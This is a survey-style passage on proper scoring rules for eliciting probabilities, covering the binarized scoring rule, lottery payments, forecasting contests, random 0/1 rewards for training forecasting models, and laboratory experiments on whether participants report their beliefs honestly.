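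Karni's mechanism gives weaker incentives than the binarized quadratic score. Misreporting by 0.1 lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point under Karni's mechanism and by one point under the binarized rule, which amounts to 4 and 8 cents with an $8 prize. Healy proves that no rule paying in chances of winning can beat the quadratic score when rules are compared at the belief where each penalizes a small misreport least. The penalty near r is proportional to G″(r). The slope of G is the difference between the chance of winning if the event happens and the chance if it doesn't, so it must lie between −1 and 1. G″ can therefore average at most 2 over reports from 0 to 1. It equals 2 everywhere under the quadratic score and 1 under Karni's mechanism.

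### Assumptions that remain

Both lotteries assume that the agent prefers a higher chance of winning the prize. This is hard to dispute, but people may still make little effort to gain a fraction of a percentage point.

The binarized rule also assumes that the agent correctly multiplies her own uncertainty about the event by the stated odds of the lottery that follows. Suppose she instead treats a chance of winning as worth its square root, then averages over the event. Her objective becomes p√S(r, 1) + (1 − p)√S(r, 0), the same as that of an agent with square-root utility who receives money, and she reports a belief of 0.75 as 0.69. An agent who first works out her overall chance c and then distorts it still reports truthfully, because any increasing function of c peaks where c does. Hossain and Okui use this to extend their result to prospect theory. Karni's mechanism assumes less, since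 the agent only has to prefer the better option in each row. Healy concludes that the list is the safer choice in theory. Which works better in the laboratory is an empirical question.

Neither lottery helps someone who cannot settle on a single probability. A person who considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.7 possible and judges each option by its worst case reports 0.5 under the binarized quadratic score, as she would if paid in money. Under Karni's mechanism she treats a bet on the event as a 40 percent chance and reports 0.4. If the scorer also asks about the opposite outcome, she reports 0.3. The two reports add up to 0.7 rather than 1, so the scorer can at least tell that she does not hold a single probability.

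Finally, the prize has to be worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens. Hossain and Okui warn that their rule fails if she has a personal stake in the event, and cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that no rule can then succeed without full knowledge of her utility. The stake may be purely financial. For example, an agent with exponential utility, where θ = 1 per unit of the prize, might own an asset that pays as much as the prize if the event happens. She would be richer in that case and value the prize only 37 percent as much, so she would report a belief of 0.75 as 0.52. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, study such stakes and the hedging opportunities they create, both in theory and in an experiment.

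Lottery prizes from earlier reports can themselves create a stake. In the earlier hedging example, an agent with θ = 1 whose belief had fallen from 0.75 to 0.5 made a second report of about 0.42 when the quadratic score paid money. If each report instead earns its own lottery for a prize worth one unit, she hedges more and reports 0.36. The lotteries remove her reason to move toward 0.5, but not her reason to insure the first report. A scorer can remove that reason too by offering one prize for all the questions, with a chance of winning equal to the average score. Expected utility is then linear in the total score, so a report on one question can't insure another.

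### Contests between forecasters

Forecasting tournaments often give a single prize to whoever has the best total score. Here too, a forecaster's score affects the chance of winning a fixed prize, but the chance no longer rises in proportion to the score. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that such competition rewards exaggerated forecasts.

Suppose ten forecasters compete for one prize on ten independent questions, and all believe the probability is 0.75 on each. If all ten are honest, they tie, and each has a 10 percent chance of the prize. If one of them reports 0.8 throughout, her quadratic loss is 0.0225 lower on each event that happens and 0.0775 higher on each that doesn't. Her expected score is only 0.0025 lower per question, but she beats the other nine whenever at most two of the ten events fail to happen, which has a probability of 53 percent. Even if she claims certainty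 every time, which lowers her expected score by 0.0625 per question, she wins 24 percent of the time. Only first place wins the prize, so a forecaster gains from reporting something different from the others, and she loses no more by finishing last than by finishing second.

Sandroni and Shmaya's separate prize for each expert removes the problem, but an organizer may have only one prize to give. Witkowski and co-authors repair the contest with event lotteries. After each event, the organizer awards one point to one of the n forecasters at random, and forecaster i receives it with probability

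(1/n) × [1 + (score of i) − (average score of the others)].

These probabilities add up to 1, and none is negative if scores are between 0 and 1. At the end, the forecaster with the most points wins the prize.

For each event, a forecaster's chance of the final prize is then a constant plus a multiple of her own score on that event. The multiple is how much more likely she is to win the prize if she gets the point than if a rival does, divided by n, and it is never negative. She therefore maximizes her expected score, which means reporting honestly. The argument assumes that she regards the events as independent. If she could infer from one event's outcome how she stands on the others, the value of a point would depend on that outcome, which would act like a personal stake in the event.

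In exchange for honest reports, the organizer accepts a noisier ranking. Suppose one of ten forecasters knows every outcome in advance, while the others report 0.75 on events that have a 75 percent chance of happening. On average, she receives 11.9 percent of the points and each of the others receives 9.8 percent. Her expected lead over any one rival is as large as the standard deviation of that lead only after about 500 events.

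### Random 0/1 rewards for learners

A training program can borrow the binarized rule directly. Instead of giving a forecasting model the score S as its reward, the program gives a reward of 1 with probability S and 0 otherwise. The average reward for each report and outcome is still S. Now suppose some later step in the program applies a fixed function f to every reward. The average becomes

f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] × S(r, x),

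so as long as f(1) is greater than f(0), the honest report is still best. This is the calculation by which Schlag and van der Weele show that a person's utility function drops out, with f in place of u.

In the earlier example, capping the quadratic score at 0.85 made an honest report of 0.75 slightly worse than a report of 0.5. With random rewards, the cap turns every 1 into 0.85, and the honest report is better again, averaging 0.69 against 0.64. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1, which makes the log score improper, leaves these rewards unchanged.

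Engineers would have to meet three conditions. First, the underlying score has to be bounded, as it does for people. Second, the program has to randomize before it applies f, without averaging several random draws for one answer in between, because the average is a fraction again and f can distort it. Third, f has to be fixed. This derivation does not cover a program that divides rewards by a standard deviation computed from those same rewards, because the divisor changes with the outcomes.

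Random rewards add noise. For an honest report at a belief of 0.75, the quadratic score has a variance of 0.047 and the random reward has a variance of 0.152. Suppose the learner has to discover that reporting 0.75 earns 0.0625 more on average than reporting 0.5. With the quadratic score, this difference equals its standard error after about 12 graded answers of each kind, compared with about 87 with random rewards. Using the same draw of K for all the answers to a question lowers the 87 to about 55, because two answers then receive different rewards only when K falls between their losses. The extra noise almost disappears near certainty: at a belief of 0.99, the two variances are 0.0095 and 0.0098.

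Random rewards also undo several distortions caused by risk-sensitive objectives. The entropic objective of a 0/1 reward depends only on c, the chance of receiving 1, and increases with c, so the learner reports p at any θ. The mean minus λ times the variance is c − λc(1 − c). When λ is above 1, this initially falls as c rises from 0, but under the quadratic score the honest report still maximizes it for every belief and every λ.

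The guarantee is weaker for CVaR, the average of the worst fraction α of results. If the chance of receiving 0, which is 1 − c, is at least α, the worst fraction is all zeros and CVaR is 0. Otherwise CVaR is 1 − (1 − c)/α, which rises with c. The honest report is therefore always among the best, but it may tie with every other report. Under the quadratic score, an honest learner receives 0 with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. For any α above 0.25, honesty is therefore strictly best at every belief, whereas with the plain score and α = 0.5 the learner reported every belief between 0.25 and 0.75 as 0.5. At α = 0.1, beliefs between about 0.11 and 0.89 give a CVaR of 0 whatever the learner reports, so it has no incentive to report honestly.

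The same formula applies to a batch of questions, where c is the average chance across the batch. In the earlier batch, half the questions were coin flips and half were events with a probability of 0.95. A learner that maximized CVaR at α = 0.5 reported 0.5 for all of them. With random rewards, an honest learner receives 0 on about 15 percent of the batch, so at α = 0.5 the best report for the likely events is 0.95. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the batch contains only zeros whatever the learner reports, so the learner gets no information from training on that tenth alone.

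## Laboratory experiments: distorted reports and how to correct them

Experimenters measure misreports by paying people under a scoring rule to report the probabilities of events with known odds, such as a computer picking 75 or less when it chooses a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. Repeating this for many different probabilities gives a reporting curve, which shows what a participant reports at each true probability.

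But experimenters usually want to measure beliefs about events whose odds nobody knows, such as whether a share price will rise or another player will cooperate. Offerman and colleagues asked each person about both dice and shares in one session, so that they could use that person's answers about dice to correct the answers about shares.

### Share prices and dice

*Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, reproduces the instructions given to participants. Each participant judged 120 statements. For the first 100, they saw a graph of a real share price on the Amsterdam exchange from January to June of an unnamed past year, and judged how likely the price on 31 December was to lie in a colored area of the graph. The last 20 were about a roll of two ten-sided dice that gives a number from 1 to 100, for example that the number would be between 1 and 25.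 The payment in points was the quadratic score multiplied by 10,000, so a judgment of 30 percent earned 5,100 points if the statement was true and 9,100 if it was false.

The instructions explained why honest reports earn the most points on average. Participants imagined judging whether it had snowed in Amsterdam in March for each of 100 years, giving the same answer every time. If it had snowed in 35 of those years, answering 35 percent would earn 772,500 points in total and answering 30 percent would earn 770,000. The instructions also said that the real statements would not repeat, that there were no right or wrong answers, and that participants should choose what they liked best. Participants therefore knew which report had the highest average score but were free to prefer a safer one.

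Offerman and colleagues paid people in two ways. In treatment ONE, they drew one of the 120 statements at random and paid a euro for every 500 points it had earned, up to 20 euros. In treatment ALL, they divided the sum of all 120 scores by 60,000, so the most anyone could earn was again 20 euros, but no single statement was worth more than 17 cents. In a variant of ALL, they asked for a "number" instead of a "probability judgment", which tests whether people answer more honestly when they see the word "probability".

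A careless answer costs the same on average in both treatments, but the risk is very different. Misreporting by 0.1 on one statement costs about a sixth of a cent, through a small chance of losing 20 cents in ONE and a sure reduction in the total in ALL. A participant with exponential utility and θ = 2, with payments in units of 20 euros, would report a belief of 0.75 as 0.64 in ONE. In ALL, her report would be within 0.002 of her belief if the events were independent, because each gamble is 120 times smaller. However, ALL also lets her hedge one statement against another when both concern the same share, which ONE does not.

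Offerman and Palley (2016), in *Lossed in translation*, report that the 93 participants in the earlier study answered exactly 50 percent on 15.3 percent of the statements with known odds. The chances ranged from 5 to 100 percent, and honest reporting would have produced that answer 5 percent of the time. Smooth risk aversion cannot explain the excess, because it never moves a report all the way to 50 percent.

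### Reading the curve backwards

Suppose a participant reports 65 percent when the dice give a 75 percent chance. If she also reports 65 percent for a statement about a share, the experimenter records her belief as 75 percent. This correction requires her reports to rise with the chance, so that each report corresponds to only one chance, but it requires no assumption about the shape of her utility function or whether she weights probabilities.

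Where the experimenter is willing to assume a utility function, a formula can replace the curve. Solving the first-order condition for the belief gives

p = r / [r + (1 − r) × u′(S(r, 1)) / u′(S(r, 0))].

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, in *Appendix E. Algebraic Elaborations*, work this out for a person whose marginal utility is 0.26 × s^(−1.26), where s is the quadratic score on a scale from 0 to 1. Her relative risk aversion is constant at 1.26. Suppose she reports 0.70:

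1. Her score is 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not.
2. The ratio of marginal utilities is (0.91/0.51)^(−1.26), or about 0.48. An extra point is worth about half as much to her when she has won as when she has lost.
3. Her belief is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.48), or about 0.83.

The same formula turns a report of 0.6 into a belief of 0.68, and a report of 0.8 into 0.93. If she also weights probabilities, the 0.83 is a decision weight, and the experimenter has to undo the weighting too. To do this, the appendix inverts a two-parameter weighting curve, w(p) = exp(−β(−log p)^α). With β = 1 and α = 0.65, for example, a weight of 0.83 corresponds to a belief of 0.93. With corrections this large, the result depends heavily on getting both the utility curve and the weighting curve right.

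Using the reporting curve to infer beliefs from reports also magnifies noise. For a person with θ = 2, the report rises by only half a percentage point for each percentage point of belief near 0.5, so an error of 5 percentage points in the report becomes an error of 10 in the corrected belief.

### Do the corrected beliefs add up?

Nobody knows the true probability that an unnamed share would end the year in the colored area, so Offerman and colleagues could not check the corrected reports against it. They tested additivity instead. If two areas of a graph don't overlap, the probability of landing in either should equal the sum of the two separate probabilities. Risk aversion makes a person's reports break this rule even when her beliefs obey it. Suppose a graph is divided into three areas and the person in the worked example gives each a probability of one third. She would report about 0.41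 for each, and the three reports would add up to 1.22. Correcting them brings the total back to 1.

In the experiment, the correction reduced the violations of additivity but did not eliminate them. Some of the remaining violations may be noise, which the correction can enlarge. Others may come from people who have no single probability for a share price. For example, a participant might be risk neutral about dice, so that her dice answers call for no correction, but think the probability of each of the three areas could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.45 and judge every bet by its worst case. Under the quadratic score she would report 0.45 for each area, so her reports would total 1.35 both before and after the correction.

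The experimenter has to divide the possibilities into at least three parts to see the violation. Asking only about an event and its opposite is not enough, because under a symmetric rule, reporting 0.45 for an event is the same gamble as reporting 0.55 for its opposite. A consistent participant's two answers therefore add up to 1 whatever her beliefs are.

### Estimating risk attitudes and beliefs together

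Andersen, Fountain, Harrison and Rutström (2014), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, pursue the same goal statistically. Participants choose between lotteries with stated odds and also make reports under a scoring rule. The researchers model both kinds of choice with the same utility function and, optionally, the same probability weighting curve. They then estimate the parameters and beliefs that together make all the observed choices most likely.

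The lottery choices narrow the range of θ, which a single report cannot do. If they only narrow it to between 1 and 2, a report of 0.64 under the quadratic score could mean any belief from 0.70 to 0.76. Joint estimation shows this uncertainty, which an experimenter would miss by plugging in a single best estimate of θ.

Both methods require extra questions. Offerman and colleagues gave each person 20 dice statements, so an experimenter who wanted only one or two beliefs from each participant would spend most of the session on calibration. Joint estimation instead needs a set of lottery choices. Pooling these choices across people can reduce the number of questions per person, but it yields the beliefs of a typical participant rather than those of an individual. Joint estimation also relies more heavily on the model. If people evaluate lotteries differently from scoring-rule payments, the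 difference will bias the estimated beliefs.

### Why people say exactly one half

Offerman and Palley wanted a correction that needs no extra questions, and began with the surplus of 50 percent reports. They explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They propose that even in an experiment that never takes money away, a participant forms an expectation of what her report will earn and feels anything below it as a loss.

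Call that expectation E, and suppose a report pays x if it turns out well, with probability p, and y if it turns out badly. Let λ say how much more heavily she feels a loss than a gain. In the simplest version of the model, with no other curvature and no probability weighting, E is the level at which her possible gain and loss balance:

p(x − E) = λ(1 − p)(E − y).

Solving for E gives an average of x and y with weights proportional to p and λ(1 − p), so she behaves like a risk-neutral person who has divided the odds of the good result by λ. Offerman and Palley use λ = 2.4, based on earlier estimates for the general population. A belief of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3.75 to 1, so she reports 0.79. She reports a belief of 0.75 as 0.56. At a belief of 0.7, the divided odds are slightly below even, so neither betting on the event nor betting against it looks worthwhile. She reports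 0.5 for this belief and every other between about 0.29 and 0.71.

In this model, her expectation moves with the payments, so multiplying them all by a constant or adding a fixed fee doesn't change her best report. Paying in small amounts reduces the distortion under exponential utility, but it would not do so here.

### Shrinking the losses

To correct the distortion, Offerman and Palley start from the quadratic score 1 − 4(r − x)², which is zero at a report of 0.5 whichever outcome occurs, and divide only the negative scores by a number L. If loss aversion is the only departure from risk neutrality, setting L equal to the loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels it exactly, so the honest report is best. Curvature in how people value gains and losses raises the required L from 2.4 to about 3.0, and probability weighting raises it to 3.7.

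Participants in the experiment received a fixed 12 euros plus three euros per unit of score. Under the ordinary rule, a report of 70 percent paid 13.92 euros if the event happened and 9.12 euros if it did not. With L = 3.7, the second payment rises to about 11.22 euros. A participant who reported 50 percent always received 12 euros.

Offerman and Palley recruited 183 undergraduates at the University of Amsterdam, who earned 13 euros on average for about 35 minutes. In each of 20 rounds, participants judged the chance that a randomly drawn whole number would fall in a given range. They received no feedback between rounds and were paid for one round chosen at random. One group was scored with the ordinary rule, a second with a moderate correction and a third with the full correction of 3.7. Participants in a fourth group first chose among 12 coin flips, ranging from one that paid 24.25 or 3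 euros to one that paid 8.93 euros either way. They were then scored with a rule designed for the degree of loss aversion that their choice implied.

| Result in Offerman and Palley | Ordinary rule | Moderate correction | L = 3.7 | Individual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
| Average error, in percentage points | 12.9 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| Average bias toward 50 percent, in points | 12.0 | 5.7 | −1.0 | 3.9 |
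| Reports of exactly 50 percent | 39.8% | 23.5% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| The same, when the true chance was 45 or 55 percent | 62.2% | 39.3% | 22.8% | 24.0% |

Under the ordinary rule, four reports in ten were exactly 50 percent. With L = 3.7, the average bias disappeared. This is good evidence for the size of the correction, because Offerman and Palley derived that value from other people's studies before they saw these reports. The corrected rules also reduced the number of participants whose reports barely followed the true chances. The rank correlation between reports and true chances was 0.5 or less for 20 percent of participants under the ordinary rule, compared with 2.2 percent under the full correction.

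Individual reports improved less than the average did. The typical error fell from 12.9 points to 7.9, and the difference between the full and moderate corrections could easily be due to chance. Biases varied about as much under the full correction as under the ordinary rule, with standard deviations of 13.5 and 13.3 points. The full correction moved the center of the distribution to zero but left some people exaggerating and others still hedging.

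This is what one would expect if people differ in loss aversion. Under the rule with L = 3.7, a risk-neutral participant with a belief of 0.6 does best to report 0.85. In the fourth group, 14 percent of participants chose the coin flip that a risk-neutral person would choose. Tailoring the rule to each person should have helped them, but individual correction did slightly worse than uniform correction. The difference in average error was not statistically significant. Offerman and Palley suggest that one coin-flip choice may measure loss aversion too imprecisely. If so, measurement errors would have made the tailored payments less accurate.

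The ordinary rule gave the most accurate reports when the true chance was close to 50 percent, but nearly everyone reported 50 percent in that range, so honest reporting doesn't fully explain the accuracy. The reports were far less accurate when the true chance was above about 65 percent or below about 35 percent. An experimenter who doesn't know the true chance can't tell whether it falls in the range where the rule gives accurate reports.

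### A bonus on one outcome

Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011) proposed a different way to remove the surplus of 50 percent reports. They add a fixed sum to the quadratic payment for one of the two outcomes, which leaves the rule proper.

The surplus arises because the outcome that pays more switches as the report passes 0.5. A bonus as large as the maximum score, paid if the event happens, prevents this. With scores from 0 to 1 and a bonus of 1, the event pays at least as much as its opposite whatever the participant reports. A loss-averse participant with λ = 2.4 then divides the odds of the event by 2.4 at every belief. She reports beliefs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as 0.15, 0.29 and 0.49, whereas under the ordinary rule she would report all three as 0.5.

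These reports are much too low to use directly. But each belief now leads to a different report, so the method of Offerman and colleagues can recover the belief from the participant's answers to questions with known odds. Kothiyal and colleagues did not test this idea in an experiment. It requires weaker assumptions about how people evaluate risk than dividing losses by L does, but many more questions.

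### Outside money and hedging

In many economic experiments, participants report their beliefs alongside another paid task. Armantier and Treich used theory and an experiment to study how reports change when the experimenter raises the scoring-rule payments, when participants have a financial stake in the event, and when they can hedge by taking another action. They found complicated distortions, and doubt that proper scoring rules can recover beliefs in general settings.

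Experimenters can tell the explanations apart by raising payments, which pushes reports further toward 0.5 under exponential utility but leaves them unchanged under constant relative risk aversion or in Offerman and Palley's model.

A stake in the event can move a report much further. Suppose a participant will earn 10 euros from a game if her partner cooperates and nothing otherwise. She thinks the probability of cooperation is 0.75, and a quadratic score pays her up to 2 euros for forecasting it. If her θ is 1, with payments measured in units of 10 euros, she would report 0.73 without the game and 0.52 with it. Cutting the maximum forecast payment to 20 cents would leave her report at 0.52, because the difference in her wealth between the two outcomes comes almost entirely from the game.

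If she can also place other bets, her report may reveal nothing about her belief. Suppose she can buy or sell any number of tickets that cost 60 cents and pay one euro if the event happens. Each possible report gives her one payment if the event happens and another if it doesn't. The market value of this pair of payments is highest when she reports 0.6, the price of the ticket. With scores of up to one euro, reporting 0.6 and buying 0.3 of a ticket leaves her 2.25 cents richer, whether or not the event happens, than reporting her true belief of 0.75. She can then trade tickets to get whatever exposure to the event she wants, so she does best to report 0.6 whatever she believes.

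*Belief Elicitation in Experiments: Is There a Hedging Problem?* (Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and Normann, 2010) compares the ordinary design, in which participants are paid for both a game and a forecast, with one that in theory removes any reason to hedge by paying them for only one of the two. The experiments showed little evidence of hedging unless the opportunity was very prominent. When participants could easily see the opportunity and had a strong incentive to use it, many hedged, and some others changed their play because they expected their partners to hedge.

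Paying for one randomly chosen task is inexpensive, so an experimenter has little reason to rely on participants overlooking the chance to hedge. The random draw removes only hedging, though. A participant paid for the forecast alone is still risk-averse, and the one in the example would report 0.73 instead of 0.75.

### From known odds to unknown ones

The strongest evidence for the corrections comes from experiments where the true probability is already known, so nobody needs corrected reports to estimate it. Offerman and Palley compared every report with a true probability and found that correction removed the bias. But their participants knew how the computer drew the number, so the results can't show how the same payments affect reports when people have to form their own beliefs.

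Offerman and colleagues also asked about events without known odds. For these events, the correction assumes that a participant who believes a statement about shares has a 75 percent chance of being true treats it exactly like a 75 percent chance with dice. People who dislike betting on unfamiliar odds violate this assumption. Reversing the curve always recovers the known chance that the participant treats as equivalent to the event. That number may be more useful than her belief for predicting which bets she will accept, but it can be higher or lower than the probability she believes, and asking more questions about dice will not reveal the difference.

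Additivity is only a partial check on the result. A participant who ignored the graphs and gave each of three areas a corrected probability of one third would pass it. An experimenter could also check whether statements about the shares with a corrected probability of 80 percent came true about 80 percent of the time. If they came true only 65 percent of the time, the correction might have overshot, or the participants might have been overconfident about shares.

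## Laboratory experiments: does the binarized scoring rule work?

Correcting reports afterwards requires extra questions, and adjusting the payments requires assumptions about how people value risk. The binarized rule, which rewards reports with chances of winning a fixed prize, should need neither. In experiments, people usually report more accurately under this rule than when the same score is paid in money. But many still misreport, and they do so more often when they can see exactly what chances each report gives them.

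### What a misreport costs

Suppose a participant believes that an event has a probability of 0.7, and her quadratic score sets her chance of winning $8.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. She also has to do some arithmetic to notice the loss. The misreport lowers her chance by 7 points if the event happens and raises it by 13 points if it doesn't. She has to weight these changes by their probabilities to see that she loses 4.9 points (0.7 × 7) and gains only 3.9 (0.3 × 13). Someone who skips this step may think the lower report is better.

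### Comparisons with payment in money

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. A computer drew a ball from an urn of 100 balls in three colors. The students knew how many balls of each color the urn held, and each reported the chance that the drawn ball was a given color. After ten unpaid practice rounds, every student answered one paid question under the binarized rule and one under the quadratic rule, in random order. Under the binarized rule, a student gained 600 yen if she won and lost 200 yen otherwise. Under the quadratic rule, she received 600 yen minus 800 times her squared error. An honest report earned the same amount on average under both rules.

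In the October 2010 draft of their paper, which uses 276 of the 306 paid answers, the mean squared error was 106 under the binarized rule and 170 under the quadratic rule, in squared percentage points. If the two rules worked equally well, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. The draft describes reports under the binarized rule as 8 points closer to the truth, but 8 is the square root of the difference between the two mean squared errors. The square roots of the errors themselves are 10.3 and 13.0 points, so the typical improvement is closer to 3 points.

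The pattern of errors supports the theory more strongly than the size of the improvement does. Students who were more risk averse in separate lottery questions gave flatter reports under the quadratic rule, while risk aversion made no detectable difference under the binarized rule. Even so, reports under the binarized rule were not fully honest. The line Hossain and Okui fitted to them gives an average report of about 12 percent when the true chance is 10 percent, and about 85 percent when it is 90 percent. In the journal version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui also found that reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule.

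Hossain and Okui's students read the instructions for both rules together, so some may have guessed what the experiment was about. Studies also usually use only one rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, therefore had 60 people at the University of Melbourne start with the binarized rule and another 60 start with the quadratic rule, and compared only their first five answers. The urns held 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 red balls out of 100. Erkal and colleagues kept all the data, whereas Hossain and Okui's published analysis had dropped the least accurate 5 percent of answers and some other large errors.

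| Results in Erkal and colleagues for true chances other than 50 percent, in percentage points | Binarized | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, everyone | 10 | 13 |
| Average error, risk-averse participants | 9 | 15 |
| Average error, risk-neutral participants | 12 | 10 |
| Average error, risk-seeking participants | 11 | 11 |
| Average distance of report from 50, everyone | 24 | 22 |
| Average distance of report from 50, risk-averse participants | 25 | 19 |

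The binarized rule helped the risk-averse participants, who made up 60 percent of the sample, and made no significant difference to anyone else. The theory predicts these results for risk-averse and risk-neutral people. It also predicts that risk seekers will report more accurately under the binarized rule. They did not, but there were only 17 of them, too few for a reliable test. For the whole group, the difference in accuracy between the rules was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the difference in the reports' distance from 50 was not. Erkal and colleagues also found that the order of the two rules affected the results when they compared each person's answers under both, which is a reason to be careful with the original design.

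Honest reports would have averaged 32.5 points from 50, but reports under the binarized rule averaged 24. Random errors may account for some of the gap, because a report for a 90 percent chance has more room to err toward the middle than toward certainty. Still, participants seem to have moved their reports toward 50 even though the rule removes a risk-averse person's reason to do so.

In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) tested the rule on beliefs that participants formed themselves. At Georgia State University, 138 people watched a cage of 100 red and white balls spin ten times and then reported the chance of drawing a red one. Each person made a single paid report, whose score determined a payment of up to $50 for 68 of them and the chance of winning $50 for the other 70. If people are risk averse and the lottery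 cancels the effect of risk aversion, the second group's reports should be further from 50 percent and closer to the true share of red balls.

As expected, reports were on average farther from 50 with the lottery than with money (18.7 points against 14.2) and closer to the true share (12.8 points against 15.2). Harrison and colleagues also estimated the money group's risk aversion from lottery choices by other people in the same population, and used the estimate to infer the group's beliefs. In three of the four sessions, these corrected beliefs were 30, 62 and 71 percent, while the lottery group's uncorrected reports averaged 27, 66 and 76. The differences were not statistically significant, but each session had only about 17 people in each group, so the test could easily miss a gap of several points.

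### Do lottery tickets make people risk neutral?

These results disagree with an older finding about payment in lottery tickets in general. If tickets work as intended, a participant should always choose the option with the highest average number of tickets. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), in *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, had people choose between gambles and value them, paying one group in tickets and another in money. The ticket group departed further from risk neutrality than the money group. The gap widened when participants could easily look up the average and spread of each gamble's payoffs.

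Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout replied that many tests of ticket payments had also tested other assumptions. Some used auctions, where the researchers had to assume that bidders correctly anticipated one another. Others asked for many choices and paid for one at random, which works only if people treat each choice as if it were the only one. The experiment in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013) avoided both assumptions. Participants were generally risk averse when the gambles paid money, and ticket payments moved them significantly toward risk neutrality.

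The same researchers and a fourth colleague then tested a case where paying in lottery tickets should make no difference, because, as they had shown earlier, ordinary risk aversion barely distorts a report of a whole probability distribution. In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues, 2014), 126 people divided 100 tokens among ten ranges for the share of red balls in a cage. The average report was 2 points higher under lottery payment than under money payment, a difference well within chance. If tickets had systematically confused people, the reports would probably have differed more.

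The reply shows that tickets reduce risk aversion on average, but not that they make people risk neutral. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, tested ticket payments in two standard tasks for measuring risk attitudes and found that, depending on the task, fewer than half of the participants acted as if risk neutral. If the same is true of forecasts, a group's average report could improve while many of its members still misreported.

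### What participants do when they know the odds

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule's incentives make people honest, which a comparison with the quadratic rule cannot show. They varied how much participants knew about the payment while keeping the payment itself the same. If the incentives encourage honesty, people who understand them better should report more truthfully.

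In the experiment, 299 students at the University of Pittsburgh each played ten rounds. In each round, the computer picked a red or a blue urn. The screen showed the chance that it had picked the red one, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent, and the participant reported that chance for a possible $8 prize. Since the right answer was on the screen, a participant who understood the task and wanted the prize had no reason to enter anything else. All participants read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning.

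Danz and colleagues divided the students into five groups of about 60:

- **Information:** the screen showed the chance of winning for each possible report, both if the urn was red and if it was blue. Participants also read how the rule worked and saw the chances they had earned after each round.
- **Calculator:** participants received the same information and a tool that combined the two chances into an overall chance of winning.
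- **No information:** participants knew about the prize and that honesty was best, but saw no figures for their chances of winning.
- **Feedback:** participants started with no figures, then saw the chances they had earned at the end of each round.
- **Description:** participants read how the rule worked but saw no figures.

Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false.

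| Percentage of false reports | All rounds | Stated chance of 50% | Other stated chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| Calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 |
| No information | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 |
| Description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 |

People who saw the figures misreported about twice as often as people who did not. Only 15 percent of the Information group reported the stated chance correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 50 percent of the No-information group. The working paper *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) had already reported error rates "in excess of 40 percent" with transparent incentives. Small slips explain little of the misreporting, since the average false report in the Information group was 16.7 points off. When Danz and colleagues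 ignored errors of up to 5 points, the rate of false reports for stated chances other than 50 percent only fell from 52.8 to 40.6 percent.

The extra false reports in the Information group were mostly shifted toward the center. When the stated chance was not 50 percent, 28.3 percent of this group's reports were between that chance and 50 percent, or at 50 percent itself, and 17.2 percent were shifted toward the nearer extreme. In the No-information group, these shares were 5.8 and 10.8 percent. Moves toward the center account for about 70 percent of the difference in false reports between the two groups.

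The Feedback group gives the clearest evidence that the figures caused the misreports. Its members at first reported as truthfully as the No-information group, but they misreported more often as they learned what their answers had earned.

Participants made two more reports in each round, after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. They had to work out these probabilities themselves, so errors were common in every group. When the correct answer was neither certain nor close to 50 percent, the Information group reported exactly 50 percent in 11.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent for the No-information group. The effect therefore does not depend on participants being shown the answer.

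### Why the incentives discourage honesty

Economists call a payment rule incentive compatible if honest reporting is the best strategy for the people the theory describes. Danz and colleagues propose that a rule should also be behaviorally incentive compatible, meaning that it leads real people to report honestly. They suggest two minimal tests. Telling people about the incentives should make their reports more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the payments on offer should pick the one the rule is designed to make them choose.

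The binarized rule failed both tests. For the second, Danz and colleagues gave participants a fixed chance of red and a list of paired winning chances like the one in the table at the start of this section, without asking for a belief. Most participants did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and they tended to choose pairs nearer the center. The problem therefore lies partly in the payments, not only in how the question asks for a probability.

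The theory doesn't cover these choices because it assumes that participants combine the two chances correctly. Danz and colleagues used the calculator group to test how much that step matters. Based on the false-report rates for stated chances other than 50 percent, they roughly attribute 38 percent of the Information group's misreports to the task itself, since these occurred even without any figures. They attribute another 25 percent to trouble combining the chances and the remaining 37 percent to some other feature of the incentives. The calculator also eliminated the pull toward the center, but its overall effect on false reports was not statistically significant in a two-sided test.

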